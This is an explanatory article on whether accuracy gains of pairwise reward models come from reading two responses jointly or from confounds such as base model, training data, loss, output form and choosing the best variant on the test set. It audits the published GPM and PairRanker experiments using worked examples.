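# Confounds when crediting pairwise reward model gains to joint attention

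## What it means to credit a gain to reading two responses together

A reward model scores how good a language model's response is. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of which response to a prompt people liked better. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped turn early language models into usable chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps in which developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data for a reward model, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. In both uses the reward model is used in place of a human judge, so its mistakes can affect how the language model is trained or which response is picked.

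Most reward models score each response alone. Others, called pairwise models, take two responses at once and predict which is better. When a pairwise model is more accurate, its developers often attribute the gain to reading both responses together. That may be right, but the two models usually also differ in other ways.

### How a scalar reward model learns from pairs

To create preference data, a person usually reads a prompt and two responses and marks which response is better. Lambert gives two example scales for this, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Developers generally reduce the mark to a binary label, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some pairs need no human judge. For a mathematics problem, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Otherwise, "chosen" means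 only that the response was judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

A reward model trained on comparisons between responses does not have to compare responses itself. A scalar reward model reads one prompt and one response and returns a single number. Developers build one by adding a small linear layer to a pretrained network (the base model). This layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a score.

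The usual training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. It treats the probability that one response beats another as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the model gives the first response a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a judge prefers the first response. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response, which is 0.37 if the judge chose the first response and 1.17 if the judge chose the second. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them.

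Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions behind this formula: every response has a fixed underlying value, each judge perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between a judge's two biases follows a logistic distribution. They also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and that an ordinary classifier can be trained to do this too. Developers can therefore change the loss whether or not the model sees two responses together.

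### Separate encoding and joint reading

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer of the network, attention updates each token's representation using information only from tokens in the same input, giving more weight to some than to others.

Separate encoding means processing each response with the prompt but without the other response. Joint reading means processing both responses in one input, so the tokens of one can attend to those of the other. A joint pairwise model is a reward model that uses joint reading to predict which of two responses is better.

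Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and two responses:

- Response A: "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408."
- Response B: "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 418."

Suppose responses A and B are identical except that A gives the sum of 340 and 68 as 408, and B gives it as 418. Under separate encoding, the network runs once on the prompt with A and once on the prompt with B, so B gets a lower score only if the network detects that 340 and 68 do not make 418. Under joint reading, the tokens of "418" can attend to "408", and because the rest of the text matches, the network can find the one place where the responses disagree.

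Finding where the two responses differ does not show which one is correct. The joint pairwise model still has to do the sum, and a scalar reward model that can do the sum will rank the pair correctly by scoring each response separately. Joint reading helps most when the network is partly able to do the arithmetic but the error changes the scalar score only slightly.

How much each response can draw on the other depends on the network. In an encoder such as RoBERTa, attention runs in both directions, so each response can draw on the other. Most current language models use a causal mask, which limits each token to the tokens before it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a joint model of this kind, in which each response attends to the prompt and all earlier responses. With two responses, such a model processes the first just as it would under separate encoding,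 and only the second can draw on the other.

### The argument for joint reading

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-BLENDER* that scoring responses individually "may fail to capture crucial nuances", an argument that later work repeats. They collected responses to the same prompt from 11 open-source language models and wanted to select the best one. Existing rankers, including the reward model behind InstructGPT, scored each response individually. Jiang and colleagues thought this adequate when responses clearly differ in quality, but pointed out that capable models tend to produce responses that are all fairly good and only marginally different in quality. Short responses may differ by a few words and still vary greatly in helpfulness or harm. They also noted that even people can find it hard to judge a response without a direct comparison.

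The ranker released as PairRM places the prompt and two responses in one sequence. It computes a score for each response that is specific to that pair, and the difference between the scores is its confidence that the first response is better.

The argument is plausible, but it omits that when two responses share nearly all their words, much of the irrelevant variation in their scores cancels without any joint reading. Most of what raises or lowers one score moves the other in the same direction, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference. Experiments are needed to determine whether what remains is large enough to rank subtle pairs correctly, and the "may" in the conclusion leaves that open.

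Researchers still build on the idea of reading responses together. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model to write down the material differences between two responses before it judges them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scores several solutions in one input, on the ground that language models judge more reliably when they see several instances together. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which studies reward models for generated images and video, instead used separate scores to train its generator. It found that many pairwise verdicts changed when the two candidates swapped places.

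### How RewardBench counts accuracy

Many claims about joint reading rest on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 response pairs that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A scalar reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen response gets the higher score. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and random guessing gives 50%. The pairs fall into four categories:

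- Chat: open-ended requests where one response is more thorough or correct than the other.
- Chat Hard: trick questions, and responses that look good but answer a slightly different instruction.
- Safety: requests that a model should refuse, and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning: mathematics solutions and computer programs, each in a correct and a faulty version.

Many of the program pairs differ by only one or two tokens, like the two sums above, so the test contains the kind of pair for which Jiang and colleagues expected joint reading to help. The overall score averages the categories, and the original leaderboard also counted a group of older test sets at half weight.

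A joint pairwise model does not give a response a single score, so an item counts as a win when the model, given both responses, prefers the chosen one. The order of the responses can affect the result. Order averaging addresses this by running the model a second time with the order swapped and averaging the two results.

### The claim as a counterfactual

To say that joint reading made a model more accurate is to predict that an otherwise identical model without attention between the two responses would be less accurate. This second model must still process both responses, because it cannot rank a pair from only one of them.

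Comparing a joint pairwise model with an existing scalar reward model does not test that prediction. Suppose the joint model scores 84% and the scalar model 80%. A third model, identical to the joint model except that neither response can attend to the other, would show how much of the gap comes from joint reading. If the third model scored 83%, joint reading would account for one point and the other differences for three. If it scored 79%, joint reading would have raised the score by five points and the other differences would have lowered it by one. The published gap is four points in both cases, so a reader who has only the 84% and 80% scores cannot tell which case holds.

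The same reasoning applies when the pairwise model loses. PairRM scored 49.0% on the Reasoning category in the results of Lambert and colleagues, slightly worse than guessing. This does not show that joint reading does harm, because PairRM has only 400 million parameters, while the top 20 open models in their ranking all have at least seven billion.

Crediting a gain to the wrong change is an old problem in machine learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises papers that propose many changes at once without an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. Sometimes a single change produced the whole improvement. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) calls the error "bad credit assignment" and says that gains credited to a new architecture most often come from elsewhere, such as data preparation or tuning.

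A confound is a difference between two models, other than the one being credited, that could explain the gap in their results. The table lists the confounds to look for when a joint pairwise model beats a scalar reward model. The last entry is chance, which can produce a gap even though it is not a difference between the models.

| Rival explanation | How it could put the pairwise model ahead |
|---|---|
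| Base model | It starts from a stronger pretrained network. |
| Training data | It learns from more pairs, cleaner pairs or pairs closer to the test. |
| Tuning | Its developers tried more settings for it than for the scalar model. |
| Loss | Its loss suits the labels better than the scalar model's loss does. |
| Output form | It can give any verdict on a pair; the scalar model must fit one score to each response. |
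| Readout | It uses the probability of the token "A"; the scalar model relies on a new linear layer. |
| Inference computation | It runs more often per pair, or writes out its reasoning first. |
| Test pairs | The test favours pairs that suit it, or repeats pairs from its training. |
| Chance | On a few hundred pairs, accuracy can shift by a point or two through sampling alone. |

The form of a model's output is easy to confuse with whether it reads the two responses together. A general preference model can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whether or not it reads the responses together.

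Some of these effects are large. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 base models and tuned the learning rate for each. Replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size raised RewardBench performance by 3% to 14%, without any change in how the models read responses.

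Training data can matter as much. Lambert and colleagues tested two versions of Zephyr-7B, a chat model that can also serve as a reward model. The versions differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset, but one scored 74.3% on Safety and the other 61.0%.

The amount of computation needed at inference depends on the task. To rank 11 responses, a scalar reward model runs 11 times. The full procedure of Jiang and colleagues compares every pair of responses in both orders, which takes 110 runs. If the pairwise model is better at picking the best response, that advantage could come partly from averaging over so many comparisons.

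The table can be applied to an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained reward models for questions about images and video and compared joint with separate scoring on the same base model. With Molmo2-4B as the base, joint scoring averaged 64.8% across six test sets and separate scoring 54.0%. The base model can't explain this difference, but the loss also changed. The joint model was trained to pick the best of all the responses with a cross-entropy loss, while the separate model used the Bradley–Terry loss. The two losses are equivalent for two responses, but 35.1% of the training samples had more, so the full 10.8-point gain can't be credited to joint reading without a further test.

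The size of the gain was also unstable. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the base model, it shrank to 2.1 points, and separate scoring did better on three of the six test sets, by between 2 and 4 points. Yang and colleagues' headline Molmo2-4B model averaged 71.2%, which is 6.4 points above the joint model in their comparison. Joint reading cannot explain that difference, because both models score responses jointly.

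## Separate joint reading from the other changes that come with a pairwise model

Replacing a scalar reward model with a pairwise model usually changes two things. The network can use one response while it processes the other, and its output no longer has to be the difference between two fixed scores. Either change could raise accuracy, and a model can have one without the other. To judge a claim about joint reading, it helps to list, for each model compared, what text goes into each run of the network and how the model turns the result into a preference.

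### Two choices and four kinds of model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the General Preference embedding Model (GPM), which changes only the output form. It encodes each response separately, as a scalar reward model does, but turns it into a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of a single score. The paper also describes a joint model by Munos and colleagues, which prompts a language model to output 1 or 2 for the better of two summaries. Its preference score is the network's raw output for one chosen token.

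These, together with PairRM and ordinary scalar models, fill a two-by-two table. In the formulas, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and s is the preference score. A positive s means the model ranks y₁ above y₂, and σ(s) is its predicted probability that y₁ is preferred.

| | Difference of two scores | General output form |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate encoding** | s = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)<br>Scalar reward models | s = g(h(x, y₁), h(x, y₂))<br>GPM |
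| **Joint reading** | s = u₁(x, y₁, y₂) − u₂(x, y₁, y₂)<br>PairRM | s = f(x, y₁, y₂)<br>The "1 or 2" model of Munos and colleagues |

The functions r and h each take one response, so what the network computes about y₁ doesn't depend on y₂. The function r returns a number, h returns a vector, and g compares two vectors. The functions u₁, u₂ and f take both responses.

Two models in the same column differ in joint reading, and two models in the same row differ in output form. A scalar reward model and the "1 or 2" model differ in both, so comparing them can't separate how much each difference contributes to the gap. Measuring each contribution would require models in all four cells, trained the same way.

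The training loss does not determine which cell a model belongs to. The classifier that Sun and colleagues propose as an alternative to Bradley–Terry training still gives each response its own score, so it belongs with the scalar reward models.

Under separate encoding, the output form limits which preferences a model can express. A difference of two fixed scores always produces a ranking, while a general rule g can produce a cycle. Joint reading removes this limit even when the output is a difference. Any unrestricted score f can be written as u₁ − u₂, with u₁ = f/2 and u₂ = −f/2, so a joint model with two scores can express every verdict that an unrestricted joint model can. The two joint cells differ only in readout.

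The joint model of Yang and colleagues is a partial exception. It processes all the responses to a prompt in one input and gives each a single score, so its preferences within that input always form a ranking. They could still form a cycle if a developer ran the model on one pair at a time.

### Which tokens can attend to which

Models that use joint reading can differ in how much of it they do, depending on the attention mask, the rule that sets which tokens each token can attend to. The table shows what each part of the input can attend to in the two common kinds of network when the prompt comes first and the responses follow.

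| Tokens in | Separate encoding, causal decoder | Joint reading, causal decoder | Joint reading, two-way encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Earlier prompt tokens | Earlier prompt tokens | Prompt and both responses |
| First response | Prompt, earlier tokens of the first response | Prompt, earlier tokens of the first response | Prompt and both responses |
| Second response | Prompt, earlier tokens of the second response | Prompt, all of the first response, earlier tokens of the second | Prompt and both responses |
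| A final token after both | Does not exist | Prompt and both responses | Prompt and both responses |

In a two-way encoder such as PairRM's, even the network's representation of the prompt depends on which two responses follow it.

In a causal decoder, only the second response can attend to the other, so any comparison must happen in the second response's tokens or in later tokens. For example, if the correct answer to 17 × 24 comes first and the faulty one second, the tokens of "418" can attend to those of "408".

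Swapping the order lets "408" attend to "418" instead. For a decoder, order averaging therefore supplies the direction of attention that a single run lacks, as well as cancelling a preference for one position, but it doubles the computation. A joint decoder with order averaging is still not equivalent to a two-way encoder, because no single run contains both directions.

The place where the developer takes the output from the network matters too. Some decoders produce a score at the end of each response. The first score is then an ordinary scalar score, and only the second depends on both responses:

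s = r(x, y₁) − u(x, y₁, y₂)

Other decoders produce a verdict at a final token after both responses. That token can attend to every token of both responses in every layer, so it can compare them in detail even if a mask stops the responses from attending to each other. A model with such a mask falls between joint reading and full separate encoding, which runs the model on each response separately and combines only the final results.

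Zhang and colleagues attribute the order effects of joint models to the causal mask and to position encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. Developers commonly shuffle the order of responses in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues say the output remains "highly asymmetric". Scalar reward models avoid this problem because swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores.

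### PairRM's two scores depend on the opponent

PairRM differs from a scalar reward model in how it computes scores, although it also gives each response a score and subtracts one from the other.

Jiang and colleagues place a marker token before the prompt and before each response. PairRM uses the last layer's output at each marker to represent the text that follows it. To score the first response, it joins the prompt's representation to the first response's and passes them through a small additional network. It then scores the second response the same way. Because attention runs in both directions, the first response's representation already contains information from the second response before PairRM computes the first score.

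The same response can therefore get a different score against each opponent. Suppose PairRM compared three responses and returned these scores:

- A against B: A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.4, so A wins by 0.5.
- B against C: B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.5, so B wins by 0.3.
- C against A: C scores 0.7 and A scores 0.2, so C wins by 0.5.

Each verdict is the difference between two scores, yet the verdicts form a cycle. A scalar reward model could not produce this cycle, because it would give A the same score in both of A's comparisons.

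Replacing a scalar reward model with PairRM thus introduces joint reading and removes the requirement that the outputs form a ranking. It also changes the loss, since PairRM's loss applies the logistic function to each score separately, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss applies it to the difference between the scores.

### How the General Preference embedding Model works

GPM allows a cleaner test of the output form, because it keeps separate encoding. The network runs on the prompt and one response, and a small added layer converts its final internal state into a vector with an even number of coordinates. A second run does the same for the other response. GPM then combines the two vectors, v₁ and v₂, with a fixed formula:

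s(y₁ beats y₂) = ⟨R v₁, v₂⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The matrix R consists of blocks of two rows and two columns, each of this form:

R = [ 0 −1 ; 1 0 ]

With one block, each response has two coordinates, a and b. Multiplying out gives:

s(y₁ beats y₂) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

With more blocks, GPM computes this quantity for each pair of coordinates and adds the results. An optional gate weights the blocks based only on the prompt.

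The formula is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of s. GPM therefore has no order effect, and a response compared with itself scores exactly 0.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where a is the response's scalar score and b is 1 for every response, so the formula becomes a₁ − a₂. With the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 from the earlier example, the vectors are (1.2, 1) and (0.4, 1), and s is 1.2 × 1 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, which gives the same 69% as before. GPM also lets b vary from one response to another.

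That is enough to represent a cycle. Give three responses vectors of length 1 that point in directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The preference scores are then:

- A beats B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- B beats C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- C beats A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each response beats the next with probability σ(0.866), or about 70%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, the formula can reproduce any set of preference scores in which swapping the two responses reverses the score's sign.

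GPM reads each response separately. It computes the vector for A from the prompt and A alone, so the same vector can be reused in every comparison. To compare 11 responses in all 55 pairings, GPM runs the network 11 times, as a scalar reward model does, and the rest is multiplication. If GPM is more accurate than a scalar reward model, the gain has to come from the output form, some other difference in training, or chance.

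### The test on cyclic preferences

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether GPM can learn cycles. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, so that a response could win one comparison on honesty and lose another on helpfulness. Leaving out one criterion at a time gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances. The base model was Gemma-2B-it, a chat model from Google with about two billion parameters.

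| Criterion left out | Scalar model with Bradley–Terry loss | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 62.4% | 100% |
| Honesty | 61.6% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Helpfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

The scalar model could not have come close to 100%, however well Zhang and colleagues had trained it. Suppose A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A scalar model that gets the first two pairs right must score A above B and B above C, so it also scores A above C and gets the third pair wrong. The same happens whichever two pairs the model gets right, so its accuracy on a three-response cycle cannot exceed 66.7%. Of the six rankings of three responses, three get two pairs right and three get only one, which is why a random ranking averages 50%.

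Given that limit, 62.9% is a fairly good result for a scalar model. Zhang and colleagues say any Bradley–Terry model behaves like a random guess on cyclic preferences, but that description fits only the dataset without truthfulness.

The Bradley–Terry loss also does little to push a scalar model toward the limit. On a balanced cycle, the loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score. Each pair then contributes 0.69, for a total of 2.08. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 would get two pairs right but raise the total to 2.75, because ranking the third pair wrongly by a margin of 2 adds more loss than the two correct verdicts remove.

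GPM's perfect results show what its output form can represent. They are weaker evidence of how well it generalises, because a network of this size could easily have memorised the few hundred training instances over 50 passes. They also provide little evidence of how common cycles are among real judges. UltraFeedback's ratings are numbers, which cannot form a cycle on a single scale, so these cycles exist only because the criterion changed between comparisons.

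GPM scores 100% on these datasets without any attention between the responses. If a joint pairwise model also scored 100%, that score alone would not show that joint attention produced the gain over the scalar model's 50.0% to 62.9%.

### GPM's gains on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues then compared GPM with a scalar baseline on RewardBench. They trained both on about 80,000 preference pairs that Skywork had selected from public datasets. With Gemma-2B-it as the base model, GPM's average score was 82.29, compared with 74.85 for the baseline. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPM scored 91.90 and the baseline 90.56.

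Had GPM processed the two responses together, the 7.44-point gain on Gemma would have looked like strong evidence for joint reading.

The ability to represent cycles may not have produced the gain either. The two responses in a RewardBench item cannot form a cycle, so a scalar reward model could get any item right. A more flexible output could still have helped during training, for example by making the preference data easier to fit, but the RewardBench scores don't show whether this happened.

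How much of the gain is real also depends on how Zhang and colleagues arrived at the GPM figure and how strong the baseline was. Scalar reward models from other developers help in judging the baseline. Skywork trained one from the same Llama model on its own data. A developer with the account name Ray2333 published another, *Gemma 2B rewardmodel ft*, trained from Gemma-2B-it on Skywork's data.

| Average RewardBench score | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
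|---|---|---|
| Scalar baseline of Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 90.56 |
| GPM, lowest of 16 variants | 80.18 | 90.18 |
| GPM, mean of 16 variants | 81.05 | 91.03 |
| GPM, highest of 16 variants | 82.29 | 91.90 |
| Scalar model from another developer | 80.5 (Ray2333) | 92.5 (Skywork) |

### Picking the best variant on the test set

Zhang and colleagues published results for 16 variants of GPM on each base model. Each variant uses vectors of 2, 4, 6 or 8 coordinates, with or without the gate, and with or without scaling every vector to length 1. The figures of 82.29 and 91.90 are the highest RewardBench scores among the 16 variants on their respective base models.

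This inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. On Llama, the 16 variants have a mean of about 91.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.56. If they differed only by chance, the best would typically be about one point above the mean, and it is actually 0.87 above. The mean GPM score is 0.47 points above the baseline, compared with 1.34 for the best variant, and three variants score below the baseline.

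However, chance does not explain all of the differences between variants. On Llama, the four that use both the gate and scaled vectors score 91.37, 91.60, 91.86 and 91.90, all above the baseline. The mean of all 16 may therefore understate what a well-designed GPM can do. One way to check is to choose the variant on one base model and look up its score on the other. The best variant on Gemma uses six coordinates with both the gate and scaled vectors. It scores 91.86 on Llama, 1.30 points above the baseline.

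That check is only partly independent, because both base models were tested on the same items. Among variants with the gate, scaling the vectors also affected the two models differently, raising the score at all four sizes on Llama but lowering it at three of the four on Gemma. A reasonable estimate of the gain on Llama is 0.5 to 1.3 points. To narrow that range, a developer would choose the variant on separate validation pairs and run only that one on RewardBench. The baseline should get as many attempts as GPM.

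Picking the best variant matters much less on Gemma. Even the lowest-scoring of the 16 variants is 5.3 points above the baseline, so the selection cannot explain the gain.

### Whether the baseline was strong enough

In the published settings, both models use the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. GPM has one more listed setting, β, which Zhang and colleagues tuned on validation data. During training, GPM divides the preference score by β before applying the logistic function.

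The pairwise model needs β because, with one block and vectors of length 1, s cannot exceed 1. Without β, the model could never give a preference a probability above 73%. Dividing by the chosen value of 0.1 raises the score of 0.866 in the cycle above to 8.66, and the probability to 99.98%. A scalar reward model does not need β because its scores can grow as large as training requires. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that a scalar model with 27 billion parameters averaged 93.7 with a similar adjustment to the Bradley–Terry loss and 93.8 without it. Tuning β for the baseline would therefore probably not have closed the gap, although a smaller model might respond differently.

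The shared learning rate is harder to dismiss as a confound, because a rate that suits one output form may not suit the other. Only a separate learning rate search for each model would settle whether it contributed to the gain.

The other developers' results suggest that the baselines could have scored higher. On Llama, Skywork's scalar model scored 92.5, which is 1.9 points above the baseline of Zhang and colleagues and 0.6 above their best GPM variant. Skywork later removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, and a scalar model trained on the cleaned data scored 93.1, compared with 92.2 for the released GPM on the same leaderboard. Training by a different developer thus changed a scalar model's score on this base by more than GPM's whole gain. Skywork's methods might have raised GPM's score as well, so the comparison does not show that a general output form is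 useless at this size.

Larger changes in data have an even larger effect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists a scalar model based on Llama-3.1-8B at 96.4 and another, trained on more data, at 97.8.

The baseline looks weak on Gemma. It scored 67.32 on Chat, while the best GPM variant scored 79.61. This difference accounts for 3.1 of the 7.4 points gained in the average.

The base model can score much higher than 67.32 on Chat. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports a plain scalar model, trained from Gemma-2B-it on other data, that scored 95.8 on Chat but only 37.3 on Chat Hard and 64.5 on average, so the choice of data can raise one category while lowering another. Skywork's data might therefore explain a low Chat score, but Ray2333's scalar model suggests that it is only part of the explanation. That model was also trained on Skywork's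 data, and it scored 77.9 on Chat, within the range of the 16 GPM variants.

With Ray2333's average of 80.5 as the baseline, GPM's advantage on Gemma shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.8 for the best variant. For the mean of all 16 variants, it is about 0.5 points, close to the 0.47 on Llama. Ray2333 does not state which version of Skywork's data the model used or how much tuning it received, so this is a check on the baseline and not a matched comparison.

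Ray2333's *GRM Gemma 2B rewardmodel ft*, a second scalar model built with a different training recipe, scored 84.7, higher than every GPM variant on Gemma. But it started from a network that had already been trained as a reward model, which gave it an advantage unrelated to its output form.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show how much the baseline can vary. In an earlier version of their paper, the scalar model on Gemma scored 68.9, with 58.4 on Chat, and the best GPM scored 74.5. Between the two versions, the baseline rose by about six points with the same base model and named dataset, slightly more than the 5.6-point gain the earlier version credited to GPM.

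### Training a language model with GPM

Zhang and colleagues also used GPM and the scalar baseline to train a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with both reward model sizes and two training methods, for a total of four comparisons. After each of three rounds, a language model judged the chat model's responses against those of GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions.

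With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the chat models trained with GPM had higher win rates after the last round in all four comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.3 points. Their responses were also 17% to 65% longer. Language model judges tend to favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval also reports a win rate that corrects for length. On that measure, the GPM-trained models were behind in all four comparisons after the last round, by 0.1 to 7.2 points, although they had been ahead in some earlier rounds.

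## Audit the original PairRM comparison

Jiang and colleagues based their case for joint reading on a 2023 experiment in which they trained PairRanker, a joint pairwise model, and compared it with rankers that score each response alone. They later released a version of PairRanker as PairRM. The scores are a poor guide to current reward models, because PairRanker has only about 400 million parameters and the responses came from older models such as Vicuna, Alpaca and Flan-T5. The experiment is still a good one to practise auditing on, because the published details are enough to trace most of the confounds.

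### How PairRanker works

PairRanker's base model is DeBERTa-v3-large, and its input has the format described earlier for PairRM. The experiment's checkpoint on Hugging Face truncates the prompt and each response to 128 tokens. A small five-layer network computes the scores, u₁ for the first response and u₂ for the second.

The training data came from MixInstruct, a set of 110,000 prompts with reference answers that Jiang and colleagues compiled from four public sources. Eleven open language models answered every prompt. Jiang and colleagues ranked the training responses with an automatic metric, BARTScore, instead of having a judge compare them. BARTScore uses probabilities from the language model BART to measure how similar a response is to the reference answer. For each prompt, they added the reference answer to the 11 responses and drew about five random pairs from the 66 possible ones.

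BARTScore gives each response one number, so the labels for a prompt always form a ranking, and a scalar reward model could in principle fit all of them. PairRanker's ability to represent cyclic preferences therefore did not help it fit the labels, which rules out one rival explanation for its results.

If the first response has the higher BARTScore, the loss for the pair is:

L = −log σ(u₁) − log(1 − σ(u₂))

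Training therefore raises u₁ and lowers u₂. With u₁ = 1.2 and u₂ = 0.4, the loss is 1.18. Adding 5 to both scores would raise it to 5.41, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would stay at 0.37. PairRanker therefore has to learn the absolute level of its scores as well as the difference between them. Jiang and colleagues describe their loss as binary cross-entropy, but their printed formula omits the second term. A network could minimise that formula by giving every response a high score, so the training code presumably includes the missing term.

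The later PairRM release keeps the same encoder but accepts longer inputs and has a different loss, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face.

### Results on MixInstruct

The two main baselines came from research on summarization. *SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021) encodes the source text and the summary separately and scores the summary by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) puts the source text and one summary in the same input and predicts the probability that this summary is the best one available. Both methods give each response one number, so they belong with the scalar reward models.

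ChatGPT compared the 11 responses to each test prompt in pairs, and each response's number of wins determined its rank. A ranker's GPT-Rank is the average rank of the responses it picks, so lower is better. Picking at random gives 6.14, and always picking the response from Open Assistant, the best single model, gives 3.90.

| Measure | SimCLS | SummaReranker | PairRanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean GPT-Rank (lower is better) | 3.50 | 3.66 | **3.20** |
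| Pick is ChatGPT's first choice | 26.72% | 23.89% | **30.08%** |
| Pick is in ChatGPT's top three | 60.72% | 57.54% | **65.12%** |
| Pick is at least as good as Vicuna's response | 52.11% | **55.63%** | 54.76% |
| Pick is at least as good as Open Assistant's response | 49.93% | 48.46% | **57.79%** |
| Pearson correlation with ChatGPT's ranking (× 100) | 39.89 | 41.13 | **46.98** |
| BERTScore of the pick | **73.14** | 71.60 | 72.97 |
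| BARTScore of the pick | −3.22 | −3.25 | **−3.14** |

PairRanker leads on most measures. SummaReranker leads in the comparison with Vicuna by only 0.87 points, a gap that could be due to chance on the 4,771 test prompts that ChatGPT judged. That comparison is also a weak test of a ranker, because always picking Open Assistant scores 62.78%, more than any of the three rankers. SimCLS leads on BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference answer.

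The gap between the two baselines helps show how much other design choices matter, because neither baseline reads two responses together. Their GPT-Ranks differ by 0.16, about half of PairRanker's 0.30 lead over SimCLS. Their correlations differ by only 1.24 points, and PairRanker is 5.85 points ahead of the better one. Averaging many comparisons could also help most on correlation, because that measure covers all 11 responses.

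Picking the response with the highest BARTScore, which requires the reference answer, gives a GPT-Rank of 3.69. PairRanker gets a better GPT-Rank, even though it was trained on BARTScore and doesn't use the reference at test time. One plausible reason is that BARTScore is a noisy label and training averages out some of the noise. How well a ranker does this could depend on its encoder, its tuning and the number of training pairs, as well as on joint attention.

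### ChatGPT also read the responses in pairs

ChatGPT, the judge in this experiment, read two responses jointly and chose among four verdicts: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are bad. Its verdict on a response could therefore depend on the other response, which a scalar reward model can't reproduce. A joint ranker might also react to the same contrasts as ChatGPT, such as one response being visibly more detailed than the other.

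This advantage is probably limited because PairRanker never trained on ChatGPT's verdicts, so it could not learn ChatGPT's biases directly. GPT-Rank also reduces the 55 verdicts on each prompt to one ranking, which removes much of the detail about individual pairs. But 55 comparisons cover each pair in only one order, so any bias ChatGPT had toward the first or second position could have affected the ranking.

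It's also unclear whether Jiang and colleagues showed ChatGPT the reference answers. They write that they did, but their published prompt template has no place for a reference answer.

### What differs besides joint reading

The table compares PairRanker on MixInstruct with the two baselines as their own developers described them.

| | PairRanker | SummaReranker | SimCLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in one run | Prompt and two responses | Prompt and one response | The prompt alone or one response alone |
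| Encoder | DeBERTa-v3-large | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base |
| How it computes a score | Five-layer network | Mixture of small expert networks | Cosine similarity |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on both scores in a pair | Cross-entropy, best response against the others | Margin loss on the order of all responses |
| Training texts per prompt | About five random pairs, which may include the reference | The best and the worst response | 16 responses and the reference |
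| Runs to rank 11 responses | 110 | 11 | 12 |

PairRanker differs from SimCLS in two kinds of attention at once. A response's tokens can attend to both the prompt and the other response in PairRanker, but to neither in SimCLS. SummaReranker is the closer baseline, since its response tokens can attend to the prompt.

Neither baseline uses the Bradley–Terry loss, and Jiang and colleagues did not train a ranker like InstructGPT's reward model for comparison. Their results therefore don't show that PairRanker would beat an ordinary scalar reward model on MixInstruct, even if both used the same encoder.

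PairRanker may be at a disadvantage in one respect, because its joint input has to hold two responses, which leaves less room for the prompt when the input length is fixed. The news articles in the summarization test average 857 words, and Jiang and colleagues truncate each part of the input to fit.

### Which encoders the baselines used

For MixInstruct, Jiang and colleagues name an encoder only for PairRanker. Their published training script can train PairRanker, SummaReranker or SimCLS on either DeBERTa-v3-large or RoBERTa-large, so they could have matched the encoders, but they don't specify in their instructions which one the baselines used. DeBERTa-v3-large is newer and generally does better on tests of language understanding, so a baseline built on RoBERTa-large would have started at a disadvantage.

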